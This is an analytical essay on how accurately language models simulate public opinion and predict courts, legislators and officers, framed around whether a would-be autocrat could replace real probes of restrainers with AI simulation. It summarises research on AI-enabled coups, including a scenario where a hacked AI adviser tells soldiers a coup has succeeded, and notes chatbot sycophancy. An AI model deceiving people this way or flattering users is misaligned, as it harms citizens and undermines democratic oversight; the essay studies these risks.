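Asking a model to estimate how opinion divides within a group seems to work better than adding up answers from simulated individuals. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, divided Americans into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, and chose 84 policy questions from a large 2022 survey. For each group and question, they had GPT-4o mini answer 20 times as a member of the group, and also had it estimate what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The direct estimates matched the real answers better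 in 77 per cent of cases. The simulated individuals often all gave the same answer. If 60 per cent of a group favours a law and the model picks the more likely answer every time, the simulation will show 100 per cent in favour.

Gong and colleagues could also predict about half of the variation in the direct method's errors from the question and the group alone, so a user would have some warning of when to distrust that method. They could not do the same for the method that used imaginary individuals.

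Models represent some groups worse than others. In Pew's test, the average error was 16 points for Republicans, 15 for Black adults and 12 for graduates. Survey results are less reliable for smaller groups, which may explain part of the error for Black adults, but Republicans are not a small group. Gong and colleagues also found larger errors in average opinion for conservatives than for moderates. *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was best at simulating American opinion on abortion, mainly because it did well with Democratic or liberal respondents. A president who wants to know whether his own supporters would desert him needs accurate predictions for specific groups.

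Models can also caricature the differences between groups. Ma and colleagues had three models answer as American respondents to a 2012 survey about which kinds of music they liked. The simulated respondents liked too many kinds, and their answers exaggerated how tastes differ by gender and race and reproduced outdated links between taste and social class. Similar errors about a religious minority or soldiers' families could badly mislead a government.

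Ku and colleagues ran a harder test using a survey that followed Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave models a person's answers to 28 questions and had them predict the same person's answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52 per cent of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 47 per cent of the time, and a random forest, an older statistical method trained on other respondents' answers, reached 58 per cent. The prompts also included the overall distribution of answers, which would not be available for a question no pollster had asked.

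One of those questions was whether it would be good to have a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament or elections. The models were right 47 per cent of the time on average, and their answers varied between a third and a half as much as the real answers. They did better on the question of which party was best at improving welfare, where knowing a person's party helps a great deal.

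| Study | Model | People and questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Claude Opus 4.6 | Three American surveys from 2026, with 3,398 to 6,700 people each | Average error of 12 points |
| Parikh and colleagues | Nine configurations | Views of two candidates, compared with five 2024 polls | Harris overestimated by 10–40%; smaller errors for Trump |
| Lam and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 2,012 people in Singapore, 27 questions | Average error of about 0.4 standard deviations; 23–24% of the real spread |
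| Gong and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | About 60,000 Americans, 84 questions | Direct estimates beat imaginary individuals in 77% of cases |
| Ku and colleagues | Qwen3.5, gpt-oss, Gemma 3 | About 600 people in Taiwan for each of 14 questions | 48–52% of answers correct |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 | 9,249 Americans, 17 kinds of music | Too many likes; distorted group differences |

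### Change after an event

The 2024 finding about survey experiments has held up better than the early claims about polls. The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. They remained accurate for studies that had not been published or posted before the model's training data ended, so GPT-4 cannot simply have memorised the results. But it systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Its predictions also correlated less closely with the actual results in a second collection of 15 "megastudies", which each test many treatments at once, though about as closely as pooled expert forecasts did.

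Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, point out other limits of the original study. The model poorly predicted how effects differ between demographic groups, and its predictions correlated weakly with the results of field experiments, which measure behaviour outside a survey. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues found a similar weakness when they repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. They recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. The reaction to a decisive move would probably involve many interactions, since the same announcement can reassure a president's supporters and anger everyone else.

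A model that gives realistic survey answers may still fail to predict how opinion changes after an event, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues. Suppose that 40 per cent of the public opposed a president before he ignored a court order and 50 per cent opposed him afterwards. A model that estimated 45 per cent both times would be only five points out each time, but it would miss the entire ten-point rise in opposition.

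Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that approval of Trump among real respondents fell from 37 per cent in January 2026 to 34 per cent in April, while approval among AI-simulated respondents stayed at 46 per cent. Approval had last been that high in Pew's polls a year earlier, soon after he returned to office. Simulated Democrats' approval was close to that of real Democrats, but 88 per cent of simulated Republicans approved of him in April, compared with 69 per cent of real Republicans.

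Out-of-date information may not be the only cause of the error, because 88 per cent was higher than Republican approval of Trump in any Pew survey since his return. The model may also have been reproducing a stereotype of a loyal Republican. Another model might have avoided the mistake. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists approval of Trump among the January questions that at least one of the two models answered to within five points.

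Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a narrower gap in accuracy between synthetic data and real polls. Across 14 races, the root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. This measure gives extra weight to large misses. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, and 14 races is a small sample. Elections may also be easier to predict than most political shocks, because most people vote for the same party as last time.

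### What a correlation of 0.85 means for one event

A correlation of 0.85 describes how closely predictions track results across hundreds of experiments. If both follow bell curves, that correlation means a model given two of the experiments at random would correctly pick the one with the larger effect about 82 per cent of the time. That could help a researcher decide which of two treatments to test.

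A correlation of 0.85 is less helpful for predicting a single event. The square of 0.85 is 0.72, so the predictions account for 72 per cent of the variation between effects and leave 28 per cent unexplained. If real effects have a standard deviation of four points, a prediction will typically be wrong by 4 × √0.28, or about 2.1 points, even after someone has corrected for the model's tendency to exaggerate. If the corrected prediction is that an announcement will lower the president's support by two points, his support could plausibly fall by six points or rise by two, and there is about a one-in-six chance that it would not fall at all.

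A correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. A model that doubled every effect would have a perfect correlation of 1, yet it would predict a ten-point fall in support when the real fall was five points. Researchers can correct the exaggeration that Ashokkumar and colleagues found by comparing predictions with past experiments, but this assumes that the same correction applies to the new event. That assumption may not hold, because reading a message in an online survey is very different from learning that soldiers have surrounded parliament.

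### Simulated people who influence each other

*Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) describes agents that exchange views on a simulated network, with opinions rated from −2 (strongly opposed) to 2 (strongly supportive). Their opinions gradually moved towards neutral, regardless of which model, network or post recommendation system the researchers used.

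The researchers compared the agents with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each person repeatedly averages her contacts' opinions with the opinion she started with. Someone who starts at 2, has contacts who average −1, and gives the two equal weight will move to 0.5. Because starting opinions always count, people in this model can keep disagreeing indefinitely. The agents followed the model's broad tendencies, but they did not reproduce a substantial shift on civil rights that it predicted among the right-wing coalition. The comparison cannot show which was more accurate, because the model is a theory, not a record of what people did.

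If real people do not become more moderate in the same way, this drift would be a serious fault in a simulation of protest. The simulation would lack the people with strong opinions who are most likely to act first, and would make the public look calmer than it is.

### Attempts to correct the errors

The most direct way to improve a model's predictions is *fine-tuning*, which here means further training on people's answers to surveys or experiments. Fine-tuning on individual answers from 210 past experiments has made models' predictions more accurate. Ku and colleagues think the most promising near-term use may be to combine a model's estimates with answers from a small sample of real people. Parikh and colleagues similarly suggest using past polls to correct a model's predictions, or averaging the predictions with current polls.

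These remedies make it more important to keep the test data separate from the training data. A model trained on a survey's results may repeat them, which makes it look more accurate than it would be on a new question. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have happened in their own work, because their survey results came out in March 2023 and the model's training data ran until that October. They think the training data is unlikely to have included figures for each group, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it contained.

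Better prompts help less predictably. In the Singapore study, putting all the questions in one prompt changed the average simulated answer on whether immigration gives asylum to political refugees from 1.76 to 1.30, on a scale from 0 to 2. Both were far from the real average of 0.52. Gong and colleagues found only small effects when they added reminders to their prompts, so results may depend less on the prompt when a model estimates percentages directly.

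Safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful or controversial answers, does not seem to be the main cause of the errors. When Ku and colleagues altered three models to remove their tendency to refuse, none became more accurate overall, and one lost six percentage points. Some models in the 2024 election data did refuse to predict a candidate's popularity, and one refused for Harris but not for Trump.

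*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compared models with data from an American public deliberation project. It advises against simulating opinion without checking the results, because systematic biases could mislead policy decisions. A power-seeker would find it hardest to check the simulated reactions he cared about most. He could fine-tune a model on how people had responded to earlier, milder abuses, but he would then be relying on small steps to predict the reaction to a large one. If people hide their opposition from pollsters, a model trained on their survey answers may underestimate it too.

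### Protest and breaches of democratic norms

Field experiments offer some evidence about behaviour. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report that models predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments from the economics literature with 78 per cent accuracy. This seems to conflict with the low correlations that Anthis and colleagues mention, but the general result of an experiment may be easier to predict than the size of its effect. Many of the experiments were well known, so descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data. Accuracy varied greatly between experiments. Those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, all of which could be part of a decision to defy the government, were particularly difficult to predict.

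These studies provide very limited evidence about protest itself. Pew Research Center asked people whether they had taken part in a political campaign, meeting, protest or rally in the past two years, and at least one model came within five points of the real answer. But attending a campaign meeting is much safer than facing riot police, and the question was about the past. A model that can estimate how many people usually take part in politics may still be unable to predict what would bring out more of them.

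None of the studies described here tested whether a model could predict turnout at a particular protest, or how people would react to a leader who broke democratic rules. Researchers could test the second by adapting Yeung's experiment, in which Americans judged a governor's successive violations. They could write new violations, have a model predict how many participants would vote to remove the governor after each one, then run the experiment and compare the results. Even accurate predictions would only be about answers people gave privately and without risk. To test predictions of protest turnout, researchers would have to record forecasts for many events beforehand, then decide how to count the crowds, because police and organisers often disagree about how many people came.

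A power-seeker could also ask a model directly how likely a general strike is, instead of simulating people's reactions. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a report that AI models have probably caught up with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting events, on a set of questions called ForecastBench. Direct forecasts may well prove more accurate than simulated crowds. But general strikes against unconstitutional acts are rare, so a model could have an excellent overall record despite having rarely, if ever, been tested on one.

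## How well AI models predict judges, legislators, officers and editors

A general strike takes thousands of people, but five judges on a court of nine can rule that a president may not postpone an election, and a few commanders can decide whether soldiers clear the streets. Silicon sampling is poorly suited to predicting such small groups. When a pollster misjudges individual voters, many of the errors cancel out. When a court splits five to four, a forecaster who predicts eight votes correctly but gets one member of the majority wrong also gets the ruling wrong.

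There is also much more evidence available about some groups than others. A long-serving US Supreme Court justice has cast more than a thousand published votes, while most brigadiers have left no comparable record. Members of these groups also influence each other's decisions, and a power-seeker would most want to know what they would do in a situation few of them have faced.

### Judges

Most research on predicting judges concerns the US Supreme Court, which publishes every justice's vote and usually either affirms or reverses a lower court's decision. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases by a random selection of facts, such as the legal issue, the lower court and how often a justice had voted to reverse. Using only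 information from before each decision, the program correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of outcomes across the terms from 1816 to 2015.

Guessing the most common outcome of the previous ten terms would have been right 67.5 per cent of the time. Always guessing "reverse" would have been right in 63 per cent of cases over the last 35 terms, perhaps because the justices choose which cases to hear and have more to gain by overturning a decision than by upholding it. After John Roberts became chief justice in 2005, the program did worse relative to both rules than it had before.

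People predicted the Supreme Court's decisions better than the program did. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) examined an online contest with more than 7,000 participants. The best method of combining their predictions was right in 80.8 per cent of cases, though this figure is somewhat too high because the method was picked from more than 275,000 that the researchers tried. Josh Blackman, who founded the contest, wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that its best players got up to 85 per cent right. He thinks the Court has since become more predictable because new appointments have left fewer votes in doubt.

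Language models may now have caught up with human forecasters. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms, using information from the lower court's decision, the written arguments and the hearing transcript. Tested on the 2024 term, the model predicted 82 per cent of cases and 74 per cent of individual votes, compared with 76 per cent of cases and 80 per cent of votes in the human contest. A forecaster can get more votes wrong but more cases right, because misjudging two dissenters in a seven-to-two ruling does not change the winner. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) notes that the side asking for reversal has historically won at least 66 per cent of the time, so the model probably beat a simple rule of always predicting reversal comfortably. But the term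 had fewer than 60 cases, so the 82 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the model's lead over the human crowd on cases could be luck.

General-purpose models had more trouble with the 2025 term. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every argued case. Much of the models' accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. They predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow technical grounds. Surprising decisions are unlikely to explain the models' trouble, because Nielson (2026), in *An Unsurprising Term from an Unsurprising Court*, thought the Court had decided almost every case as most observers expected.

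Two recent rulings on presidential power show how ideology can mislead people trying to predict justices' votes. The Supreme Court ruled six to three against Donald Trump both when he tried to take control of the National Guard in Illinois and when he imposed worldwide tariffs. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* points out that Brett Kavanaugh and Neil Gorsuch, both Trump appointees, swapped sides between the two cases, while every other justice voted the same way in both. The swap didn't change the result, but a similar surprise could do so in a five-to-four case.

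A model can also seem to predict a ruling that it has memorised. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the facts and the central yes-or-no question of 110 past Supreme Court cases. The models' answers matched the Court's 91 per cent of the time, whereas always giving the more common answer would have matched 57 per cent. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to recall. They then described the legal philosophy of an unnamed justice who had written either the Court's opinion or the dissent, and asked the models how that justice had answered. The models were right 83 per cent of the time when the justice had written the Court's opinion, but only 41 per cent when the justice had written the dissent, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

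Stiglitz's test is less open to this objection because Meta released Llama 3.1 before the 2024 term began. But he used other leading models to extract information from the documents, and if any of them had learned the rulings in training, the information they extracted could have given the final model hints.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three older models on cases that had divided the judges. The models agreed with each other more often than with the courts. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), dozens of models gave their own verdicts on Supreme Court cases, and their positions were closer together than the justices' were.

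| Source | Forecaster | Cases | Correct | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Random forest | Two centuries of US Supreme Court cases | 70.2% | 67.5% (most common outcome of the previous ten terms) |
| Stiglitz | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 | 2024 term, fewer than 60 cases | 82% | About 66% (historical success rate of the side asking for reversal) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ten models given an unnamed justice's philosophy | 110 past cases | 62% | 50% (chance) |
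| *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 | Cases that divided the judges | 46–54% | 50% (chance) |

### Legislators

Legislators leave long voting records too, but a forecaster can guess most of their votes from their party. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) used language models to simulate 710 members of the parliament in 47 important votes from 2024. The researchers gave a model a description of the member and anonymised speeches from the debate, then asked it to explain its reasoning before voting for or against the proposal or abstaining. The best-performing model was a version of Llama 3, which the researchers chose because its training data ended before the first of these votes. Newer models might do better, but their training data could include the results.

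The researchers used a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses votes of a given kind or wrongly predicts that kind. The best model scored 0.793. Predicting "for" every time would have scored 0.666, because 77 per cent of the real votes were in favour.

A smaller model scored 0.681 when it had only the member's name and 0.722 when it also had the national party. Adding age, gender, birthplace, country and European political group raised the score only to 0.728, so party accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the improvement. That fits what political scientists say about the European Parliament, where national parties control who can stand at the next election.

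A power-seeker would care most about the members who might break with their party. Suppose a president's party holds 54 of 100 seats, and five of its members refuse to vote for postponing an election. A forecast that everyone will follow the party line would be right about 95 of the 100 votes but would wrongly predict that the postponement passes.

The best model almost never predicted an abstention, and it did worst on groups at the edges of the political spectrum. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that it predicted so few abstentions partly because a simulated member suffers no consequences for defying her group, while a real one may be caught between her group and her national party. They left out members who did not vote, because the records do not explain why. In El Salvador in February 2020, most deputies avoided approving Bukele's loan by staying away.

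### Officers and foreign leaders

Officers' choices seldom appear in public records, so researchers have used wargames, in which players make decisions in an invented crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a fictional confrontation between the United States and China. The players advised the American president on how to respond and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices.

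If a model gives much the same answer for a pacifist and a sociopath, it probably cannot distinguish a colonel who would refuse an unlawful order from one who would obey it. Models can also give different answers to the same crisis. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) examines this problem. The experts were playing a game in which they advised their own government about a foreign rival and had nothing to lose, so even a model that matched them perfectly would not have been tested on predicting whether a general would obey an order to arrest legislators.

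*CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (The Star, January 2025), a reprinted New York Times report, described a tool that lets CIA analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency had developed it over the previous two years, and the agency's chief technology officer praised how quickly and cheaply it had gone into use. The article gives no figure for how often the virtual leaders' answers matched what the real leaders did. The CIA's use of the tool is not evidence that it is accurate, because an analyst may find it useful for trying out questions even if she doubts the answers. Presidents' speeches and interviews also provide much more material than an ordinary colonel's public record.

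Knowing every officer's private opinion might not be enough to predict whether an army would obey, because officers face the same coordination problem as Weingast's citizens. Suppose ten commanders all believe an order is unlawful, and the government can arrest at most three who refuse. They may all refuse or all obey, depending on what each expects the others to do.

A simulation that questioned ten commanders separately could reproduce their opinions perfectly and still fail to predict the outcome of a coup. Letting the simulated commanders talk to each other would help only if the simulation also reproduced who reached whom first and what rumours they had heard by then. In Spain on 23 February 1981, armed civil guards seized the parliament and a regional commander sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos telephoned the other regional commanders and later appeared on television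 in uniform to defend the constitution. The other commanders did not join the revolt, but some may have been waiting to see which side would win. Anyone forecasting the outcome that morning would have had to anticipate the king's calls.

### Editors

None of the studies described here tests whether a model can predict what an editor will publish under pressure. Newspapers leave an enormous public record, but it omits the stories that editors dropped. A model trained on it could learn which subjects an editor covers and how she writes about them, but not how often she has given in to a threat.

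The decision to publish may not be the editor's. A lawyer may advise against it, or an owner who needs government contracts may forbid it, as Bermeo's account of Turkey suggests. Once one newspaper has published a leaked order, others may find it less dangerous to report and more embarrassing to ignore.

To test a model fairly, researchers would need editors to keep a confidential list of the stories they considered, including those they rejected, though editors under a hostile government would have good reason not to keep one. With such a list, researchers could compare the model's forecasts with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that a newspaper will treat the next scandal as it treated the last.

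### Accuracy in ordinary cases and in a crisis

Important cases can be easy to predict. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90 per cent of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to release its most controversial rulings. It also predicted disputes about judicial power more accurately than criminal procedure cases. A president might reasonably hope that the justices would divide just as predictably in a constitutional crisis.

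But the test left out the Court's emergency docket, the urgent applications that it usually decides without a hearing. A challenge to a postponed election might well arrive there first. The model would then have no transcript of the justices' questions, and such transcripts substantially improved its predictions in ordinary cases.

A judge who expects the president to ignore her ruling has to consider more than the law. She may rule against him anyway, look for a narrower ground, or wait until she has more public support. Katz and colleagues list conflict between branches of government among the influences on courts that can make a prediction model less reliable. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that traditional machine-learning models work best with plenty of recurring data and no large disturbances. A constitutional crisis is a large disturbance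 and provides little recurring data.

Suppose a model has forecast 1,000 rulings and got 900 right, but the president did not threaten to defy the court in any of those cases. Its 90 per cent record does not measure how accurate it would be if he did. Adding three cases with such a threat to the test would barely change the overall score, which would be 89.7 per cent if the model got all three wrong and 90 per cent if it got all three right.

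Scoring the crises separately would be more informative, but three are too few, because someone tossing a coin would get all three right one time in eight. Nine correct forecasts out of ten would be much more convincing, since someone tossing a coin would do that well only about once in 93 attempts. Few countries have had ten such crises, however. Researchers could add cases from abroad, though a model that predicted Polish judges well might still be wrong about Salvadoran ones.

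Stiglitz's model is well calibrated on ordinary cases, which means that outcomes it gives a 75 per cent chance happen about 75 per cent of the time. He measured calibration only on those cases, so in a crisis nobody would know whether to trust the model's predictions, even those it gave a 90 per cent chance.

The power-seeker would also have to predict several restrainers at once. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of being right about each of five restrainers, and its errors were independent, it would be right about all five only 59 per cent of the time. In practice the errors would probably be linked. A firm court ruling might encourage officers to refuse orders, for example, so a mistake about the court could lead to a mistake about the army.

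Someone planning a move could ask AI for a single forecast of whether the whole move would succeed. But *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that human professionals still beat AI forecasters in a tournament on real-world events run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Combining the AI forecasters helped only up to a point, and teams of more than about ten did worse.

A correct forecast of a ruling does not show whether anyone will enforce it. In the invented example of the dismissed official, the president could have predicted the judge's order exactly without knowing whether the payroll office would obey it.

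## Whether simulation could replace real probes

A president who ignores a court order learns whether the payroll office will obey him or the judge. If he could learn this from a simulation first, he would have less reason to ignore the order, and the judge would get no warning that he was planning anything.

### The case for substitution

A real probe uses up goodwill, and other people can see it. A simulation costs very little. The synthetic interviews in the Singapore study, for example, cost a few hundred dollars. The power-seeker can also rerun a simulation with a different date, excuse or announcement, but he can't repeat a real first defiance of a court.

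A leader can also use a simulation to ask how people would react to the decisive move itself, such as cancelling an election, without taking a small step first. People's reaction to an ignored court order is weak evidence of how they would react to a cancelled election, because they may hide their opposition or save their strength.

The most important difference between simulations and real probes may be that simulations can be run in secret. An opponent can bluff by making threats, as in Fearon's model, or by fighting early challengers, as in Kreps and Wilson's. It cannot bluff if it never learns of the test, and a simulated brigadier has no command to protect by bluffing. An accurate simulation would therefore give the power-seeker the restrainers' private information without giving the restrainers anything to observe.

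Grillo and Prato make a similar argument, that data on citizens can make testing unnecessary. Researchers who study AI and coups have made related claims, but about strategy and influence.

### AI strategists and coups that look inevitable

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. It focuses on future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and describes the AI of April 2025 as too limited to help significantly with a coup.

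One of its concerns is that a leader might have such systems while his opponents do not. They could help him win elections, choose allies, find legal loopholes and dismantle checks on his power while keeping his actions deniable. An appendix lists forecasting among the useful skills but adds that it is unclear how much better than humans AI will be at them. Since many probes are also deniable, such advice could make small steps more effective without making them unnecessary.

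None of this depends on AI predicting how restrainers would react. In the main scenarios of Forethought's report, loyal AI systems replace soldiers and officials, so the leader no longer needs to know whether people would obey him. If that happened, probing the army would become pointless, even without an accurate simulation of how officers would react. The report comes closest to discussing such predictions when it suggests that a head of state could ask AI advisers whether automated military systems were loyal enough to support a coup, but that question concerns machines rather than people.

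The report also argues that coups often succeed by making success look inevitable, which discourages opposition. In one invented scenario, most of a country's military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters here use AI to change the military's reaction rather than to predict it.

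Davidson explained the reasoning in episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers generally want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. A tenth of an army can prevail even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, as long as those soldiers don't know how many others share their preference.

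Davidson was more cautious about AI strategists. He thought exclusive access to powerful AI might not be enough for an executive coup unless the leader also used it to get loyal AI systems into the government and army. Training data contains many conversations from which models learn what persuades people. To learn strategic planning, they would need many examples in which someone acts, a complicated society responds and the result becomes known. Historical writing contains such examples only indirectly. Programming and mathematics allow quick automatic checks of an answer, but politics doesn't, so Davidson expected skill at strategic planning to come later. A simulator of political reactions would have the same difficulty.

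Hadshar told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that governments and large companies may gain much better strategic foresight than everyone else, because they have more data and could pay for millions of AI workers to analyse it. She meant a general advantage in understanding the world, which would presumably include some advantage in judging opponents.

### How accurate a simulator would have to be

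In the earlier example, a decisive move gains the power-seeker 100 against a weak opposition and loses him 200 against a strong one. With a prior of 0.6 that the opposition is weak, probing first is worth 25 to him.

Suppose he instead has a free simulator that identifies the opposition correctly with probability *a*, whether the opposition is weak or strong. In 100 situations like his, it correctly identifies 60*a* weak oppositions, and he gains 100 each time. It misidentifies 40(1 − *a*) strong ones as weak, and he loses 200 each time. The simulator is worth an average of 60*a* − 80(1 − *a*), or 140*a* − 80, per situation.

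If the simulator is right less than about 57 per cent of the time, the person testing the opposition does better to ignore it and do nothing. At 75 per cent accuracy, it is worth 25, as much as a real probe. If restrainers are watching for probes and being noticed raises the loss on each one from 5 to 15, the simulator has to be right only about 68 per cent of the time to match a real probe.

These thresholds apply to *a*, which is how often the simulator correctly predicts whether enough restrainers would act together to stop a decisive move. Nobody has measured *a*, so the thresholds may be harder to reach than they look for models that have predicted 82 per cent of a term's Supreme Court cases or scored 85 per cent on survey questions. There is no way to convert a survey score into *a*. A simulation could estimate every group's opinion of a cancelled election to within two points and still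 be wrong about whether soldiers would clear the streets.

Repeating a simulation helps little if the simulator models the army wrongly, because a thousand runs will mostly repeat the same mistake. Using several simulators would help more if their mistakes were independent. With three that were each right 75 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 84 per cent of the time.

The kind of mistake the simulator makes also matters, because the power-seeker loses twice as much from a failed move as he gains from a successful one. A simulator that always reported a weak opposition would be right 60 per cent of the time, and following it would lose him 20 on average. One that classified every weak opposition correctly but half of the strong ones as weak would be right 80 per cent of the time and gain him only 20 on average. One that was right 80 per cent of the time for both kinds would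 gain him 32.

Language models are known to tend towards the more harmful mistake. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that several chatbots adjusted their answers to match what the user seemed to believe. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering.

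A leader can reduce the problem by asking neutral questions or requesting objections to his plan. The people who build and run the simulator for him may be harder to deal with. Officials who would misreport a poll to please the president, as Russia's security service reportedly did before the invasion of Ukraine, could also misreport a simulation's results.

### What a step achieves besides information

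A simulation might predict how a judge would rule, but it could not remove the judge. However well Bukele could have predicted the rulings of El Salvador's constitutional judges, he still needed votes in the Assembly to replace them. In Fearon's model of shifting power, the aggressor has nothing to learn about its opponent, but it still advances every year because each gain makes the next one possible.

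Small steps can also set precedents and get people used to violations. Once a president has ignored one order without penalty, officials may treat the next refusal as normal, and a judge may hesitate to issue an order she expects him to ignore. Suppose this effect raises the share of weak oppositions in the worked example from 60 to 64 per cent. The plan with a probe is then worth 31 instead of 25, and the simulator has to be right 79 per cent of the time to match it.

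A simulation could therefore replace only the steps a leader takes mainly to learn something. If accurate simulators existed, he might make fewer deniable and easily reversed moves, such as ignoring an order and blaming a clerk, but he would still need laws that let him appoint judges or close newspapers. Those laws are public, so the people who could restrain him would keep much of the warning that gradual encroachment gives them. They would lose most of that warning if the leader needed no preparation except knowing that a decisive move would work, and so went straight to it.

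### What the data leave out

A simulated brigadier has no reason to bluff, but the model was trained on the words of real people who did. The simulator would somehow have to discount each claim of loyalty or threat of a strike by the right amount.

Votes, rulings and resignations are better evidence, because the people who make them may have something to lose. But most officers have no such record on unlawful orders, and if Sunstein is right about thresholds, even an honest interview would not reveal what they would do. A probe can force a choice. When a president ignores a court order, for example, the payroll clerk has to follow either the president or the court.

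Repression makes the data worse. *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI will not free autocrats from hearing only what people dare to tell them, because machine learning depends on data that fear and censorship have already distorted. An autocrat who acts on its results may then produce more distorted data, which seem to confirm that he was right. Democracies have elections and a free press to expose such mistakes, though the article says AI could damage those too.

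In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang calls a similar trade-off the "digital dictator's dilemma". The more a government represses people, the less they reveal, and the less an AI system can learn from what they write. Using data on censorship in China, he found that AI was less accurate at identifying content to censor when there had been more prior censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people said more of what they really thought. A power-seeker would most need an accurate simulator during such crises.

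Other evidence suggests that the problem has limits. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported in 2013 that Chinese censors left up much criticism of the government and mainly removed posts that might lead to collective action. The government could therefore still learn what people were complaining about. Yang also found that data from freer countries could make censorship systems more accurate. Some uses of AI do not require a government to know what anyone thinks. For example, Martin Beraja and colleagues found evidence that facial-recognition systems bought by Chinese local governments after unrest reduced later protests.

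These arguments concern established autocracies. An elected leader in the early stages of executive aggrandizement has much better data, because people still answer pollsters and newspapers still criticise him. But if he succeeds, people become more guarded, and his simulator gets worse as he approaches the decisive move. In the worked example, a fall in accuracy from 80 to 65 per cent would cut the simulator's value from 32 to 11.

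### Reactions that depend on the attempt

Even someone who knew every officer's views would not know the chance events, such as a rumour or the silence of one respected general, that shape what officers expect of each other. If, depending on such events, a decisive move would succeed on 70 mornings out of 100, even the best possible forecaster, predicting success every time, would be wrong on the other 30.

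Neither a simulation nor a quiet reaction to a real probe in March can reveal a decision that officers will make only in November. However, a probe can change what officers expect of each other. When a president openly ignores a court and nobody resists, each officer learns that the others did nothing, and may conclude that they would do nothing next time. A private simulation doesn't discourage anyone in this way, though it also doesn't alarm anyone.

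Success on the first day also doesn't guarantee success later. Davidson's AXRP interview mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic one because of widespread dissatisfaction. A useful simulator would have to predict how officials, businesses and the public would behave over months, as well as how soldiers would behave on the first day.

### Simulation as a guide to probes

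A simulator too inaccurate to replace probes could still help a leader choose which probes to make. Suppose it is right 75 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent of the probe's. If it reports a strong opposition, the probability that the opposition is weak falls from 60 to 33 per cent, and neither a probe nor a decisive move is worth making. If it reports a weak opposition, that probability rises to 82 per cent. The leader still does better to probe before making a decisive move, because the probe will reveal many of the simulator's mistakes.

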